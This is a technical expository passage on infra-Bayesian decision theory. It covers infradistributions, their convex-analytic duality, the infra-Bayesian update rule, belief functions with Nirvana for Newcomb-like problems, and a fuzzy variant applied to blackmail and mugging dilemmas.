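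In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) review the usual ways to relax the realizability assumption. One is to add a term to the regret bound that grows with the distance between the truth and the nearest model. If this term is 0.01 per round, the average regret need never fall below 0.01. These results also typically require a model that is accurate in every state, but realistic approximations tend to be inaccurate in some states. Another approach lets an adversary change the environment between episodes. For this setting, they point to a family of problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Their own solution keeps the adversary but measures regret against the highest worst-case reward that a true hypothesis guarantees.

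## Infradistributions as convex sets and as functionals, 2020

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis must give every reward function a worst-case value. A credal set does this, but conditioning the set can discard rewards that mattered to the original plan, as it did with the winnings on yellow in Ellsberg's urn. In August 2020 Kosoy and Appel introduced the *infradistribution*, a more general kind of convex set that can record such winnings.

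### Measures with a constant attached

Appel and Kosoy, who sign their introductory post as Diffractor and Vanessa, motivate the new objects with a coin game. An agent sees the result of a fair toss and says "heads" or "tails". In an environment called COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that shows and 0 otherwise. In another, called REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 if tails shows, whatever it says, but if heads shows, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has no probabilities for the two environments.

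Suppose the agent plans to say "tails" on tails, since this helps in COPY and does not reduce its reward in REVERSE HEADS. Its overall expected reward then depends on what it says on heads. In each sum below, the first number comes from the tails branch and the second from the heads branch.

| Answer on heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
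| "tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

"Tails" is the better answer. But if the agent sees heads and forgets about the tails branch, both answers have a worst case of 0, so it has no reason to prefer either. To stay consistent with its plan, it must remember the 0.5 and the 0.25.

An *a-measure* records these numbers in a pair $(m,b)$, where $m$ is a nonnegative finite measure and $b\ge 0$ is a constant. It gives a reward function $f$ the value $m(f)+b$, where $m(f)=\int f\,dm$. The measure can be written as $m=\lambda\mu$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution and $\lambda$ is the total mass. Here $\lambda$ is the weight of the branch the agent is in, and $b$ is the expected reward from the other branches. After heads, COPY has $\lambda=0.5$ and $b=0.5$, and REVERSE HEADS has $\lambda=0.5$ and $b=0.25$.

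The outcomes form a compact metric space $X$, such as the space of destinies, and reward functions are continuous with values in $[0,1]$. We write $C(X,[0,1])$ for the set of these functions. The lower expectation of $f$ under a set $B$ of pairs is

$$E_B(f)=\inf_{(m,b)\in B}\big(m(f)+b\big).$$

Two different sets can give every reward function the same lower expectation. Kosoy and Appel wanted to treat such sets as a single hypothesis, which requires some convex analysis.

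### Convex sets and separation

A set in the plane is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points, and closed if it contains its boundary. A disc that includes its edge is both. A straight line divides the plane into two half-planes, and every closed convex set is the intersection of the half-planes that contain it. For the disc, the half-planes bounded by its tangents are enough. A crescent is not an intersection of half-planes, because any half-plane that contains the crescent also contains the gap between its horns.

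A line can separate a closed convex set $K$ in the plane from any point $p$ outside it. Let $q$ be the point of $K$ nearest to $p$, and let $L$ be the line through $q$ perpendicular to the segment from $p$ to $q$. No point $k$ of $K$ can lie on the same side of $L$ as $p$, because $K$ would then contain the segment from $q$ to $k$, and points on that segment near $q$ would be closer to $p$ than $q$ is. For the disc of radius 1 around the origin and $p=(2,0)$, the nearest point is $(1,0)$, and the line $x=1.5$, halfway between the two points, separates $p$ from the disc.

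Measures on destinies form an infinite-dimensional space, where this argument from nearest points and right angles is not available. The *Hahn-Banach separation theorem* replaces it. If $K$ is a nonempty closed convex set and $p$ lies outside it, then there are a continuous linear functional $\varphi$ and a number $c$ such that

$$\varphi(p)<c\le\varphi(k)\quad\text{for every } k\in K.$$

Textbooks often state the Hahn-Banach theorem as a result about extending functionals. *The Hahn-Banach Theorem* (BJG, 2011) extends a bounded linear functional from a subspace to a larger normed space, one dimension at a time, without increasing its norm. The proof of separation uses a variant of this result to extend a functional defined on the line through $p$.

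In the weak topology, every continuous linear functional on pairs $(m,b)$ has the form $m(f)+cb$ for some continuous function $f$ and number $c$. Separating a pair from a set therefore means finding $f$ and $c$ for which $m(f)+cb$ is smaller at that pair than anywhere in the set.

### Concave functions and the Legendre-Fenchel transform

A function on an interval is concave if the region on or below its graph is convex. Applying the half-plane description to that region shows that a continuous concave function is the lower envelope of the straight lines that stay on or above its graph. The *Legendre-Fenchel transform* records the lowest such line for each slope. For a function $h$ on $[0,1]$, the lowest line of slope $s$ has the intercept

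$$b(s)=\max_{0\le x\le 1}\big(h(x)-sx\big),$$

and the lines together give back the function:

$$h(x)=\inf_s\big(sx+b(s)\big).$$

Let $h(x)=\sqrt x$ on $[0,1]$. For slopes $s\ge 1/2$, the lowest line that stays on or above the graph is a tangent with intercept $1/(4s)$. For smaller slopes, it touches the graph at the endpoint $x=1$ and has intercept $1-s$. At $x=1/4$, the lowest of all these lines has slope 1 and intercept 1/4, and its height there is $1/2=h(1/4)$.

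We can now describe $h$ either as a curve or by the lines that stay on or above it. Plotting each of these lines as a point $(s,b)$, where $s$ is its slope and $b$ its intercept, gives a closed convex region whose lower edge is the curve $b(s)$. Infradistributions have the same two descriptions, with reward functions in place of $x$ and measures in place of slopes.

### Upper completion

Suppose there are two outcomes, so that a reward function is a pair of numbers $f=(f_0,f_1)$. The a-measure with weights $(0.5,0.5)$ and constant 0 has the value $0.5f_0+0.5f_1$. The a-measure with weights $(0,0.5)$ and constant 0.5 has the value $0.5+0.5f_1$, which is never lower because $f_0$ is at most 1. Murphy picks the a-measure with the lowest value, so adding the second to a set that already contains the first changes no lower expectation.

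The difference between these a-measures has weights $(-0.5,0)$ and constant 0.5. It is not an a-measure, because one of its weights is negative. A description of everything that can be added without effect therefore has to include signed measures. If $m^-$ is the negative part of a signed measure $m$, then $(m,b)$ is an *sa-measure* when

$$b\ge m^-(X).$$

These are exactly the pairs for which $m(f)+b$ is nonnegative for every $f$ in $C(X,[0,1])$. The infimum of $m(f)$ is $-m^-(X)$, which continuous functions approach by being close to 1 where $m$ is negative and close to 0 where it is positive. Diffractor and Vanessa compare the negative measures to negative probabilities in quantum mechanics, which appear in intermediate steps but not in final results.

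The *upper completion* of a set $B$ consists of all sums of a member of $B$ and an sa-measure. Adding an sa-measure never lowers a member's value, so the upper completion has the same lower expectations as $B$.

Separation shows that nothing more can be added without effect. Let $B$ be closed, convex and equal to its own upper completion, and let $M$ be a pair outside it. Some continuous linear functional $\varphi$ is lower at $M$ than anywhere on $B$. It can't be negative on any sa-measure, because adding large multiples of that sa-measure to a member of $B$ would give members with values below $\varphi(M)$. This forces $\varphi$ to be a positive multiple of $m(f)+b$ for a function $f$ in $C(X,[0,1])$. To find $f$, write $\delta_x$ for the measure that puts mass 1 on the point $x$, and set

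$$f(x)=\frac{\varphi(\delta_x,0)}{\varphi(0,1)} .$$

The denominator is positive unless $\varphi$ is zero everywhere. The ratio is at least 0 because $(\delta_x,0)$ is an sa-measure, and at most 1 because $(-\delta_x,1)$ is one too. So there is a reward function whose value under $M$ is less than its lower expectation under $B$. Any two different sets of this kind therefore give different lower expectations for some reward function.

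### The conditions on an infradistribution

A *minimal point* of a set is a member that does not equal another member plus a nonzero sa-measure. Kosoy and Appel define a bounded infradistribution as a set $H$ of sa-measures with these properties:

- It is nonempty, so that Murphy has something to choose.
- It is closed. Including limits changes no infimum.
- It is convex. As with credal sets, including averages changes no infimum either.
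- It is upper complete, meaning that it equals its own upper completion.
- Its minimal points are a-measures. Otherwise, a reward function that is better everywhere could have a lower value.
- The total masses of its minimal points have a common upper bound.
- It is normalised: $E_H(0)=0$ and $E_H(1)=1$, as for a probability distribution.

Every member of $H$ equals a minimal point plus an sa-measure, so the minimal points alone determine the lower expectations. This can be proved using compactness. For any member $M=(m,b)$, let $S$ be the set of members that become $M$ when some sa-measure is added. Their constants are at most $b$, which bounds their negative parts and, in turn, their positive parts. Sa-measures within these bounds form a compact set, so some member of $S$ has the lowest value at the constant reward function 1/2. Every nonzero sa-measure has a positive value there, so this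 member is minimal. Kosoy and Appel proved the result with Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice, but suspected that the full axiom might not be necessary.

Compactness also ensures that the upper completion of a closed set is closed, even though sums of closed sets are not always closed. In the plane, the horizontal axis and the region on or above the curve $y=1/x$ for $x>0$ are both closed, but their sum is the set of all points with $y>0$, which is not closed. For sa-measures, the constants can't be negative, so if a sequence of sums converges, the constants in both terms stay bounded. The measures then stay bounded too, and some subsequence of each term converges.

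The function $\sqrt x$ shows what can go wrong without a bound on total mass. If there is only one outcome, a reward function is a single number $x$, and an a-measure is a line with slope $\lambda$ and intercept $b$. The lines above $\sqrt x$ satisfy every condition except the bound. Their minimal points are the pairs $(s,1/(4s))$ with $s\ge 1/2$, so their mass is unbounded. The lower expectation of reward 0 is 0, but every line in the set has a positive intercept, so Murphy can get arbitrarily close to 0 without reaching it. A bound on the masses puts the minimal points inside a compact set, which guarantees that Murphy has a worst choice for every reward function. Kosoy and Appel also study unbounded infradistributions, for which they require only that $E_H$ be uniformly continuous, as $\sqrt x$ is.

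A set that meets the other conditions can usually be normalised by shifting and rescaling:

$$(m,b)\ \mapsto\ \frac{\big(m,\ b-E_H(0)\big)}{E_H(1)-E_H(0)} .$$

After heads in the coin game, a reward of 0 on the heads branch has a worst case of 0.25, and a reward of 1 has a worst case of 0.75. Normalising subtracts 0.25 from both constants and then doubles the masses and constants. COPY now has mass 1 and constant 0.5, and REVERSE HEADS has mass 1 and constant 0. The worst case of "heads" falls from 0.25 to 0 and that of "tails" stays at 0.5, so "tails" is still better.

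Normalising fails only if $E_H(0)=E_H(1)$. Then the set has a single minimal point, consisting of the zero measure and a constant $b$. Murphy can limit the agent to a value of $b$ whatever the agent does, so the agent's choices don't matter. This corresponds to conditioning an ordinary distribution on an event of probability zero.

### The duality theorem

Each bounded infradistribution $H$ on $X$ defines a functional $h(f)=E_H(f)$ on $C(X,[0,1])$ with these properties:

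- It is concave.
- It is monotone: if $f\le g$ everywhere, then $h(f)\le h(g)$.
- It is Lipschitz: for some number $L$, $|h(f)-h(g)|$ is at most $L$ times the largest difference between $f$ and $g$.
- It satisfies $h(0)=0$ and $h(1)=1$.

The duality theorem says that every functional with these properties comes from exactly one bounded infradistribution, namely

$$H=\big\{(m,b):\ m(f)+b\ge h(f)\ \text{for every } f\in C(X,[0,1])\big\}.$$

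For a given $m$, the smallest constant that satisfies this condition is $\sup_f\big(h(f)-m(f)\big)$. So $H$ is the region on or above the graph of the Legendre-Fenchel transform of $h$, with signed measures as slopes.

Going from the set to the functional is the easier direction. Each pair gives an affine function of $f$, and $h$ is concave because it is the infimum of these functions. By the compactness argument, the infimum can be taken over minimal points alone. Their measures are nonnegative, so $h$ is monotone. If these measures have mass at most $L$, then changing the reward function changes each affine function, and therefore $h$, by at most $L$ times the largest difference between the two reward functions. The normalisation condition fixes the values of $h$ at the constant functions 0 and 1. Finally, a separation argument shows that two different infradistributions give different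 values for some reward function, so $h$ determines $H$.

In the other direction, $H$ is closed and convex because it is an intersection of half-spaces. It contains only sa-measures because $h$ is never negative, it contains the pair $(0,1)$ because $h$ never exceeds 1, and adding an sa-measure to a member preserves the inequalities. It remains to show that the lower expectation under $H$ equals $h$ and that the minimal points are a-measures with bounded mass.

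A short proof first extends $h$ to all continuous functions by

$$\hat h(f)=\sup_{g\in C(X,[0,1])}\big(h(g)-L\,\|f-g\|\big),$$

where $\|f-g\|$ is the largest difference between $f$ and $g$. This extension agrees with $h$ on $C(X,[0,1])$, and it is concave with the same Lipschitz constant $L$. Separating the region below its graph from a point on the graph gives an affine functional that touches $\hat h$ at that point and lies on or above it everywhere else. By the Riesz theorem, which requires $X$ to be compact, this functional is $m(f)+b$ for some signed measure $m$ and constant $b$. There is therefore a pair in $H$ whose value at $f$ is exactly $h(f)$.

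Now suppose that a pair in $H$ has a measure $m$ with a negative part. Removing the negative part and lowering the constant by $m^-(X)$ gives a new pair that is never higher and still lies above $h$. To check the latter at a function $f$, let $g$ be $f$ raised to nearly 1 where $m$ is negative and left nearly unchanged elsewhere. The original pair's value at $g$ is close to the new pair's value at $f$, and it is at least $h(g)$, which is at least $h(f)$ by monotonicity. So the original pair was not minimal.

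A second use of separation bounds the mass of minimal points. If $h(x)=x$ on $[0,1]$, the line $2x$ lies above $h$ but is not minimal, because the line $x$ fits between them. In general, separation gives an affine functional that lies above $\hat h$ everywhere and below the given pair on $C(X,[0,1])$. Since $\hat h$ falls no faster than $L$ in any direction, any affine functional above it has slope at most $L$. Every minimal point therefore has mass at most $L$.

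Probability distributions correspond to the linear functionals of this kind. Infradistributions relax linearity to concavity, so many definitions from probability theory carry over. For example, if $h$ is an infradistribution on $X$ and $g$ is a continuous function from $X$ to $Y$, the resulting infradistribution on $Y$ assigns a reward function $f$ the value $h(f\circ g)$, as with ordinary expectations.

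Kosoy and Appel thought the basic results about minimal points and upper completion were elementary, and that someone had probably already proved them in more generality.

### An example with two outcomes

Let $f=(f_0,f_1)$ again, and consider

$$h(f)=\min\big(0.5f_0+0.5f_1,\ 0.2+0.8f_0\big).$$

Both expressions are affine and never decrease when $f_0$ or $f_1$ increases, so $h$ is concave, monotone and Lipschitz. It also satisfies $h(0,0)=0$ and $h(1,1)=1$, so it is an infradistribution. But $h(0,1)=h(0,0.5)=0.2$, so halving the reward function does not change the value. The lower expectation of a credal set is positively homogeneous and would have fallen to 0.1, so no credal set produces $h$.

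The graph of $h$ over the square of reward functions is a roof made of two flat pieces, which meet along the line $f_1=0.4+0.6f_0$. A plane lies on or above this roof if it does so at the corners of the two pieces, which are at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$, $(0,0.4)$ and $(0,1)$. For a pair with weights $(m_0,m_1)$ and constant $b$, this gives five inequalities:

$$b\ge0,\qquad m_0+b\ge0.5,\qquad m_0+m_1+b\ge1,$$
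$$0.4m_1+b\ge0.2,\qquad m_1+b\ge0.2 .$$

In the three-dimensional space of triples $(m_0,m_1,b)$, the infradistribution is the intersection of these five half-spaces. Its minimal points form the edge from $(0.5,0.5,0)$ to $(0.8,0,0.2)$, whose endpoints correspond to the two expressions in the definition of $h$. Upper completion adds the rest of the solid, including the signed triple $(0.5,-0.5,1)$. Removing the negative part of this triple, as in the proof of the theorem, gives $(0.5,0,0.5)$, which is still not minimal because $0.5+0.5f_0$ is never less than $0.2+0.8f_0$.

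This infradistribution could arise from an ordinary credal set. Suppose there was a third outcome, and the credal set consisted of the distributions $(0.5,0.5,0)$ and $(0.8,0,0.2)$ and their weighted averages. The agent would have earned 1 if the third outcome had occurred, but learns that it did not. The infra-Bayesian update keeps, as a constant term, the 0.2 that this outcome contributed to the expected value under the second distribution, and the result is $h$.

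### Crisp infradistributions

An infradistribution is *crisp* if all its minimal points have mass 1 and constant 0. The minimal points are then probability distributions, and they form a credal set. The functional of a crisp infradistribution satisfies

$$h(c+af)=c+a\,h(f)$$

whenever $a\ge0$ and both $f$ and $c+af$ take values in $[0,1]$. Conversely, any infradistribution that satisfies this equation is crisp, by the correspondence between credal sets and lower expectations. The example fails the test with $c=0$ and $a=0.5$.

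A crisp infradistribution represents the claim that the true distribution belongs to a certain credal set. If the claim is true, the agent's expected reward is at least $h(f)$. For a general infradistribution, the guaranteed expected reward depends on which distribution is true. Suppose $h(f)=0.6$ in the example with two outcomes. If the outcomes are equally likely, the expected reward is at least 0.6. If outcome 0 is certain, the expected reward is $f_0$, which is at least 0.5 because $0.2+0.8f_0$ is at least 0.6.

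### Mixtures and unions

An agent with several hypotheses can combine them in two ways. If it has a prior that gives hypothesis $h_i$ the probability $\zeta_i$, it averages their values:

$$h_{\text{mix}}(f)=\sum_i\zeta_i\,h_i(f).$$

As a set, this *mixture* contains every pair obtained by choosing one member from each hypothesis and averaging them with weights $\zeta_i$. Murphy chooses within each hypothesis but can't change the weights. If the agent has no prior and Murphy also chooses the hypothesis, the value is the smallest of the $h_i(f)$. For finitely many hypotheses, the corresponding set consists of all weighted averages of members of their *union*.

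Suppose one hypothesis puts a coin's probability of heads between 0.2 and 0.4, another puts it between 0.7 and 0.9, and each has prior probability 1/2. A bet pays 1 if it wins.

| Combination | Probability of heads | Value of a bet on heads | Value of a bet on tails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixture | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Union | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The union's range includes 0.5, which neither hypothesis allows, because the set has to be convex.

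Mixtures allow an agent to learn which hypothesis is true because evidence can shift the weights, but a union has no weights. In Rinard's urn, the union of "all green" and "a tenth green" lets the probability of "all green" be anything from 0 to 1, and evidence never narrows that range.

Mixtures and unions of finitely many bounded infradistributions are also bounded infradistributions, but a mixture of infinitely many can be unbounded. Suppose there is one outcome, and hypothesis $i=1,2,3,\dots$ has the functional $\min(4^i x,1)$ and prior probability $2^{-i}$. Each functional is Lipschitz, but the mixture has infinite slope at 0 because $\sum_i 2^{-i}4^i=\sum_i 2^i$ diverges. To rule this out, Kosoy and Appel require the prior-weighted average of the hypotheses' mass bounds to be finite. Crisp hypotheses always meet this requirement because their minimal points have mass 1.

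With more than one uncertain quantity, it also matters when Murphy chooses. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, Murphy picks a side, and the agent earns 1 if the two match. If Murphy picks after seeing the toss, the agent's value is 0. If Murphy has to pick first, it is 1/2. The *product* of infradistributions $h_1$ on $X$ and $h_2$ on $Y$ is therefore defined in a particular order:

$$(h_1\times h_2)(f)=h_1\big(x\mapsto h_2(y\mapsto f(x,y))\big).$$

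Here the choices in $h_2$ may depend on $x$. The value is 0 when $h_1$ is the coin and $h_2$ is Murphy's free choice, and 1/2 when they are swapped. The order makes no difference for ordinary probability distributions.

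## Updating beliefs and modelling policy-dependent worlds, 2020 to 2025

After an observation rules out some outcomes, the agent has to compare reward functions on those that remain. Conditioning each distribution separately can reverse the agent's earlier preferences, as in Ellsberg's urn after the announcement "not yellow". The infra-Bayesian update prevents such reversals by still counting the rewards on the excluded outcomes.

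### The update rule

Let $h$ be an infradistribution, and let $L$ be the function that equals 1 on outcomes consistent with the observation and 0 elsewhere. If the observation is a history, $L$ is the indicator of a cylinder and therefore continuous. Suppose the reward is $f$ on the remaining outcomes and would have been $g$ on the others. Before the observation, the whole plan was worth $h(Lf+(1-L)g)$. Kosoy and Appel use this number, once normalised, to value $f$ after the observation as well:

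$$h_{L,g}(f)=\frac{h\big(Lf+(1-L)g\big)-h\big((1-L)g\big)}{h\big(L+(1-L)g\big)-h\big((1-L)g\big)} .$$

The denominator, $P_g(L)$, measures how much is still at stake. If it is zero, normalisation fails and nothing the agent does from then on matters. For a noisy observation, $L$ can be any continuous function that gives the probability of each outcome producing the observation.

If $h$ is the expectation under a single probability distribution $\mu$, it is linear, so the terms with $g$ cancel:

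$$h_{L,g}(f)=\frac{\mu(Lf)}{\mu(L)} .$$

This is Bayes' rule, and an ordinary Bayesian can therefore forget what would have happened otherwise.

With a set of a-measures, the terms no longer cancel. Before rescaling, the update turns each pair $(m,b)$ into

$$\big(Lm,\ \ b+m((1-L)g)\big),$$

where $Lm$ is the part of $m$ on the remaining outcomes. The constant now includes the expected reward from the excluded outcomes. This amount generally differs from one a-measure to another, so it affects which of them is the worst case.

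Dynamic consistency follows by rearranging the formula:

$$h\big(Lf+(1-L)g\big)=h\big((1-L)g\big)+P_g(L)\,h_{L,g}(f).$$

Neither $h((1-L)g)$ nor $P_g(L)$ depends on $f$. So if $P_g(L)$ is positive, one continuation is better than another after the observation exactly when it was better before, with the rewards elsewhere held fixed.

### The urn after "not yellow"

In Ellsberg's urn, the probabilities of red, black and yellow are $(\tfrac13,\lambda,\tfrac23-\lambda)$, with $\lambda$ anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Suppose yellow would have paid $y$, and write $f_r$ and $f_b$ for the payoffs on red and black. The whole plan is worth

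$$\min_\lambda\Big[\tfrac13 f_r+\lambda f_b+\big(\tfrac23-\lambda\big)y\Big]=\tfrac13 f_r+\tfrac23\min(f_b,y).$$

After "not yellow", the update gives

$$h_{L,g}(f)=\frac{f_r+2\min(f_b,y)}{1+2y}.$$

| Payoff on yellow | Value of a bet on red | Value of a bet on black |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The player keeps to the plan in both cases, betting on black if yellow would have paid 1 and on red if yellow would have paid 0. At $y=1/2$, the two bets were equally good beforehand and remain so.

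As in the earlier two-outcome example, these values require a-measures with constants, because at $y=1/2$ a bet that pays 1/2 on black is worth as much as one that pays 1.

### What the update costs

The values in the table are not estimates of the ball's colour. When $y=0$, the updated belief reduces to a single distribution in which red has probability 1, although the player has no evidence that the urn lacks black balls. When $y=1$, it reduces to the distribution with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The posterior here already depends on the agent's goals and on its plans for situations that did not arise, whereas an ordinary Bayesian could pass its posterior to an agent with different goals.

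This dependence also affects how an agent learns. For a mixture of hypotheses $h_i$ with prior weights $\zeta_i$, the updated belief is a mixture of the updated hypotheses, with new weights proportional to $\zeta_i P_g^i(L)$, where $P_g^i(L)$ is the amount at stake under $h_i$. This is Bayes' theorem with the amount at stake in place of the probability of the observation, so a hypothesis with nothing left at stake gets a weight of 0. The earlier mixture had two equally weighted hypotheses, which put a coin's probability of heads at 0.2 to 0.4 and at 0.7 to 0.9. If the coin lands heads and tails would have given a utility of 0, the amounts at stake are 0.2 and 0.7, and the second hypothesis rises to a weight of 0.78. If tails would have given a utility of 1, the amounts at stake are 0.4 and 0.9, and the second hypothesis rises only to 0.69.

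An agent can calculate the update exactly only if it knows its whole policy for the histories that did not occur. Appel and Kosoy, in *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* (2020), call this a theoretical gold standard that real agents don't meet.

Dynamic consistency also doesn't guarantee a good plan. In Roger White's example of dilation, taking the 0.40 bet on heads whatever the coin shows gains 0.10 on average. Dropping the bet in one of the two cases would lower the worst-case average gain to −0.20, so an agent with this plan keeps to it after looking. But an agent that planned never to bet also keeps to its plan, because adding a bet in only one case would lower its worst-case average gain from 0 to −0.20. To find the better plan, the agent has to compare whole policies before it looks at the coin.

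### Belief functions

A *belief function* $\Theta$ assigns to each policy $\pi$ a set $\Theta(\pi)$ of a-measures on the destinies that $\pi$ can produce. The policy's value is its lower expectation under that set. In the simplest case, the hypothesis is a set of environments, and $\Theta(\pi)$ contains the distribution $\mu^\pi$ for each environment $\mu$ in the set. The definition also allows the world to respond to the policy itself.

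*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* imposes nine conditions on a belief function, six of them adapted from the conditions on a bounded infradistribution. A single bound on the masses and constants of minimal points must hold across all policies. Normalisation applies to the policies jointly, because rescaling each policy's set separately would make values incomparable between policies. Across all policies, the lowest value of reward 0 is 0 and the highest value of reward 1 is 1.

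The *consistency* condition connects the sets of a-measures that a belief function assigns to policies of different lengths, including partial policies, which specify the agent's actions in only some situations. If an a-measure is in the set for a long policy, truncating the a-measure must give one in the set for the shorter policy. Conversely, an a-measure on infinite destinies is allowed if all its finite truncations are. The sets for complete policies therefore determine the sets for partial ones, and the sets for policies of finite length determine all the others.

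Another condition, *Hausdorff continuity*, requires that changing a policy only at very late times has little effect on the policy's set. Suppose a predictor rewards the agent today if it foresees cooperation over the next 100 rounds. Changing the policy at round one million affects nothing before about round 999,900, so the condition holds. It fails if the predictor requires cooperation forever, because a change at any round would affect today's reward. Appel and Kosoy use this condition to prove that a maximin policy exists. The ninth condition concerns Nirvana, a device they use to describe predictors.

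### Newcomb's problem and Nirvana

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either box B alone or both boxes A and B. Box A contains 1,000 dollars. A predictor called Omega has put 1 million dollars in box B if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Omega's predictions are always right, so the agent gets 1 million dollars if it takes only box B and 1,000 dollars if it takes both.

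Omega responds to the agent's policy, whereas an ordinary environment responds to histories and actions. Appel and Kosoy replace this policy-dependent environment with a set of ordinary ones, each with a different fixed prediction. Murphy chooses among them after the agent has chosen its policy. Plain maximin gives the wrong answer because Murphy can choose a false prediction. Taking one box could then yield nothing, while taking both always yields at least $1,000.

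*Nirvana* is an imaginary observation that excludes false predictions. It occurs whenever the agent's action contradicts the built-in prediction, and it ends the history with infinite reward.

| Agent's choice | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One box | 1,000,000 | Nirvana | 1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Nirvana | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Murphy avoids Nirvana by always picking the correct prediction, so the agent takes one box. The agent does not pursue Nirvana, because one of the nine conditions guarantees that Murphy can avoid it whatever the agent does. The remaining condition from the previous list ensures that the hypothesis is still consistent after every a-measure with a chance of Nirvana is removed.

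The device requires deterministic policies. An agent that tossed a fair coin to choose its action would contradict any definite prediction half the time and so would expect infinite reward.

Appel and Kosoy prove that this approach reproduces *updateless decision theory*, which chooses the policy that looks best before any observations, accounting for how the world responds to policies. When there is a set of policy-dependent environments, the agent maximises the worst case over them. The environments must all meet a common continuity requirement, so that late changes in policy have little effect on early events. The theorem assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis and does not show that an agent could learn it.

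Infinite reward causes a technical problem because a signed measure with negative mass on Nirvana would have a value of minus infinity. Appel and Kosoy consider it more elegant to let Nirvana give a reward of 1 forever. But a finite reward deters Murphy only if the agent has a large enough chance of contradicting a false prediction soon enough.

### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses

A hypothesis is *causal* if it comes from a set of ordinary environments (more precisely, environments with a mass and a constant attached), which may include Nirvana. Removing every a-measure with a chance of Nirvana leaves a *pseudocausal* hypothesis. If a pseudocausal hypothesis allows an a-measure for policy $\pi$, and that a-measure gives weight only to destinies that another policy $\pi'$ could also produce, then the hypothesis must allow it for $\pi'$ too. The two policies differ only in situations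 that this a-measure rules out, so switching between them cannot expose a false prediction. An *acausal* hypothesis also excludes Nirvana but need not have this property.

Adding Nirvana turns any pseudocausal hypothesis back into a causal one. *Proofs theorems 6 8 propositions 2 3*, part of later work on these translations, treats the hidden state of the world as a complete destiny. If the agent takes an action that differs from its destiny, it enters Nirvana and stays there. If it takes the destined action, Murphy can let the destiny continue by one step.

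A variant of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes shows where this fails. Omega now fills box B exactly when it predicts that the agent would take only B on seeing it full. An agent that would take only B if it is full and both boxes if it is empty should receive $1 million. But Murphy can choose the false prediction that the agent always takes both boxes, which leaves B empty. The agent then takes both and receives $1,000. It never sees B full, so it never contradicts the prediction and Nirvana never occurs.

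If Omega makes occasional mistakes, the agent has some chance of finding a full box and contradicting the false prediction, so the infinite reward works again. For a perfect predictor, Appel and Kosoy introduce *surmeasures*, which can mark an event of probability zero as still possible. Murphy must then avoid Nirvana even when it has probability zero but is marked as possible, which rules out the false prediction. They also offer the simpler option of working directly with the acausal belief function and giving up its description as a set of environments.

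Perfect predictors cause trouble when the agent must make a good situation worse to bring it about, because a false prediction can keep the agent out of that situation, but they are harmless when the agent must make a bad situation worse to prevent it.

### Fuzzy infra-Bayesianism

Gelb (2025), in *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, replaces Nirvana with missing probability. A *contribution* $\theta$ on a finite set $X$ assigns nonnegative weights that add up to at most 1. The missing weight is the probability of a logical contradiction, and it counts as reward 1, the highest possible. The value of a reward function $f$ is therefore

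$$\sum_{x\in X}\theta(x)f(x)+1-\sum_{x\in X}\theta(x).$$

A contribution is thus an a-measure whose constant equals its missing mass. A hypothesis is a closed convex set of contributions that contains, along with each member, every contribution with smaller weights. Removing weight never lowers the value, so these additions leave the worst case unchanged. Gelb calls such a set a *supracontribution* and interprets it as a fuzzy set of distributions. A distribution $\theta$ belongs to it to degree $p$, the largest number up to 1 for which $p\theta$ is in the set.

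One reader noted that contributions correspond to the weighted probability measures that Joseph Halpern studied. Halpern and Samantha Leung used these measures to minimise worst-case regret rather than maximise worst-case reward. The reply was that minimax regret combines poorly with learning.

Gelb models repeated problems as a process with hidden states. Each state consists of a predicted policy and the observations so far in the current episode:

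1. At the start of an episode, Murphy chooses the predicted policy.
2. If the agent's action agrees with the prediction, the next observation follows the probabilities that the problem specifies for that policy.
3. If the action disagrees, all the remaining probability disappears.
4. At the end of the episode, Murphy chooses a new prediction.

Two other well-known problems show how this works when the prediction matters only some of the time. In *XOR blackmail*, a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cause 1 million dollars of damage. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict the agent's response sends a letter only if either there are no termites and the agent will pay 1,000 dollars, or there are termites and the agent will not pay. In *counterfactual mugging*, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for 100 dollars. On tails, it gives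 the agent 10,000 dollars if the agent would have paid on heads.

With payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the values for one episode are:

| Problem and policy | Correct prediction | False prediction | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb: one box | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Newcomb: both boxes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blackmail: refuse | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Blackmail: pay | 0.989 | 1 | 0.989 |
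| Mugging: pay | 0.500 | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| Mugging: refuse | 0.010 | 1 | 0.010 |

If the agent pays the blackmailer and Murphy correctly predicts this, the letter arrives whenever there are no termites, and the value is 0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0 ≈ 0.989. If Murphy instead predicts a refusal, the letter arrives only when there are termites. Paying then contradicts the prediction, so that 1% of the probability disappears and counts as reward 1. Murphy therefore chooses the correct prediction, which gives paying a lower worst-case value than refusing.

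The infra-Bayesian agent makes the best choice in all three problems. An agent that uses *evidential decision theory*, which treats an action as evidence about the state of the world, takes one box but pays the blackmailer. An agent that uses *causal decision theory*, which considers only what an action causes, refuses to pay the blackmailer but takes both boxes, and neither of these two agents pays the mugger.

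The model fails on the transparent version of Newcomb's problem in which a perfect predictor fills box B only if the agent would take B alone on seeing it full. In the model, the best worst-case payoff is 1,000 dollars, and the agent is indifferent about what it would do with a full box. If the predictor instead fills B based on what the agent would do on seeing it empty, the agent correctly chooses to take only B if it is empty and both boxes if B is full, which yields 1,001,000 dollars.

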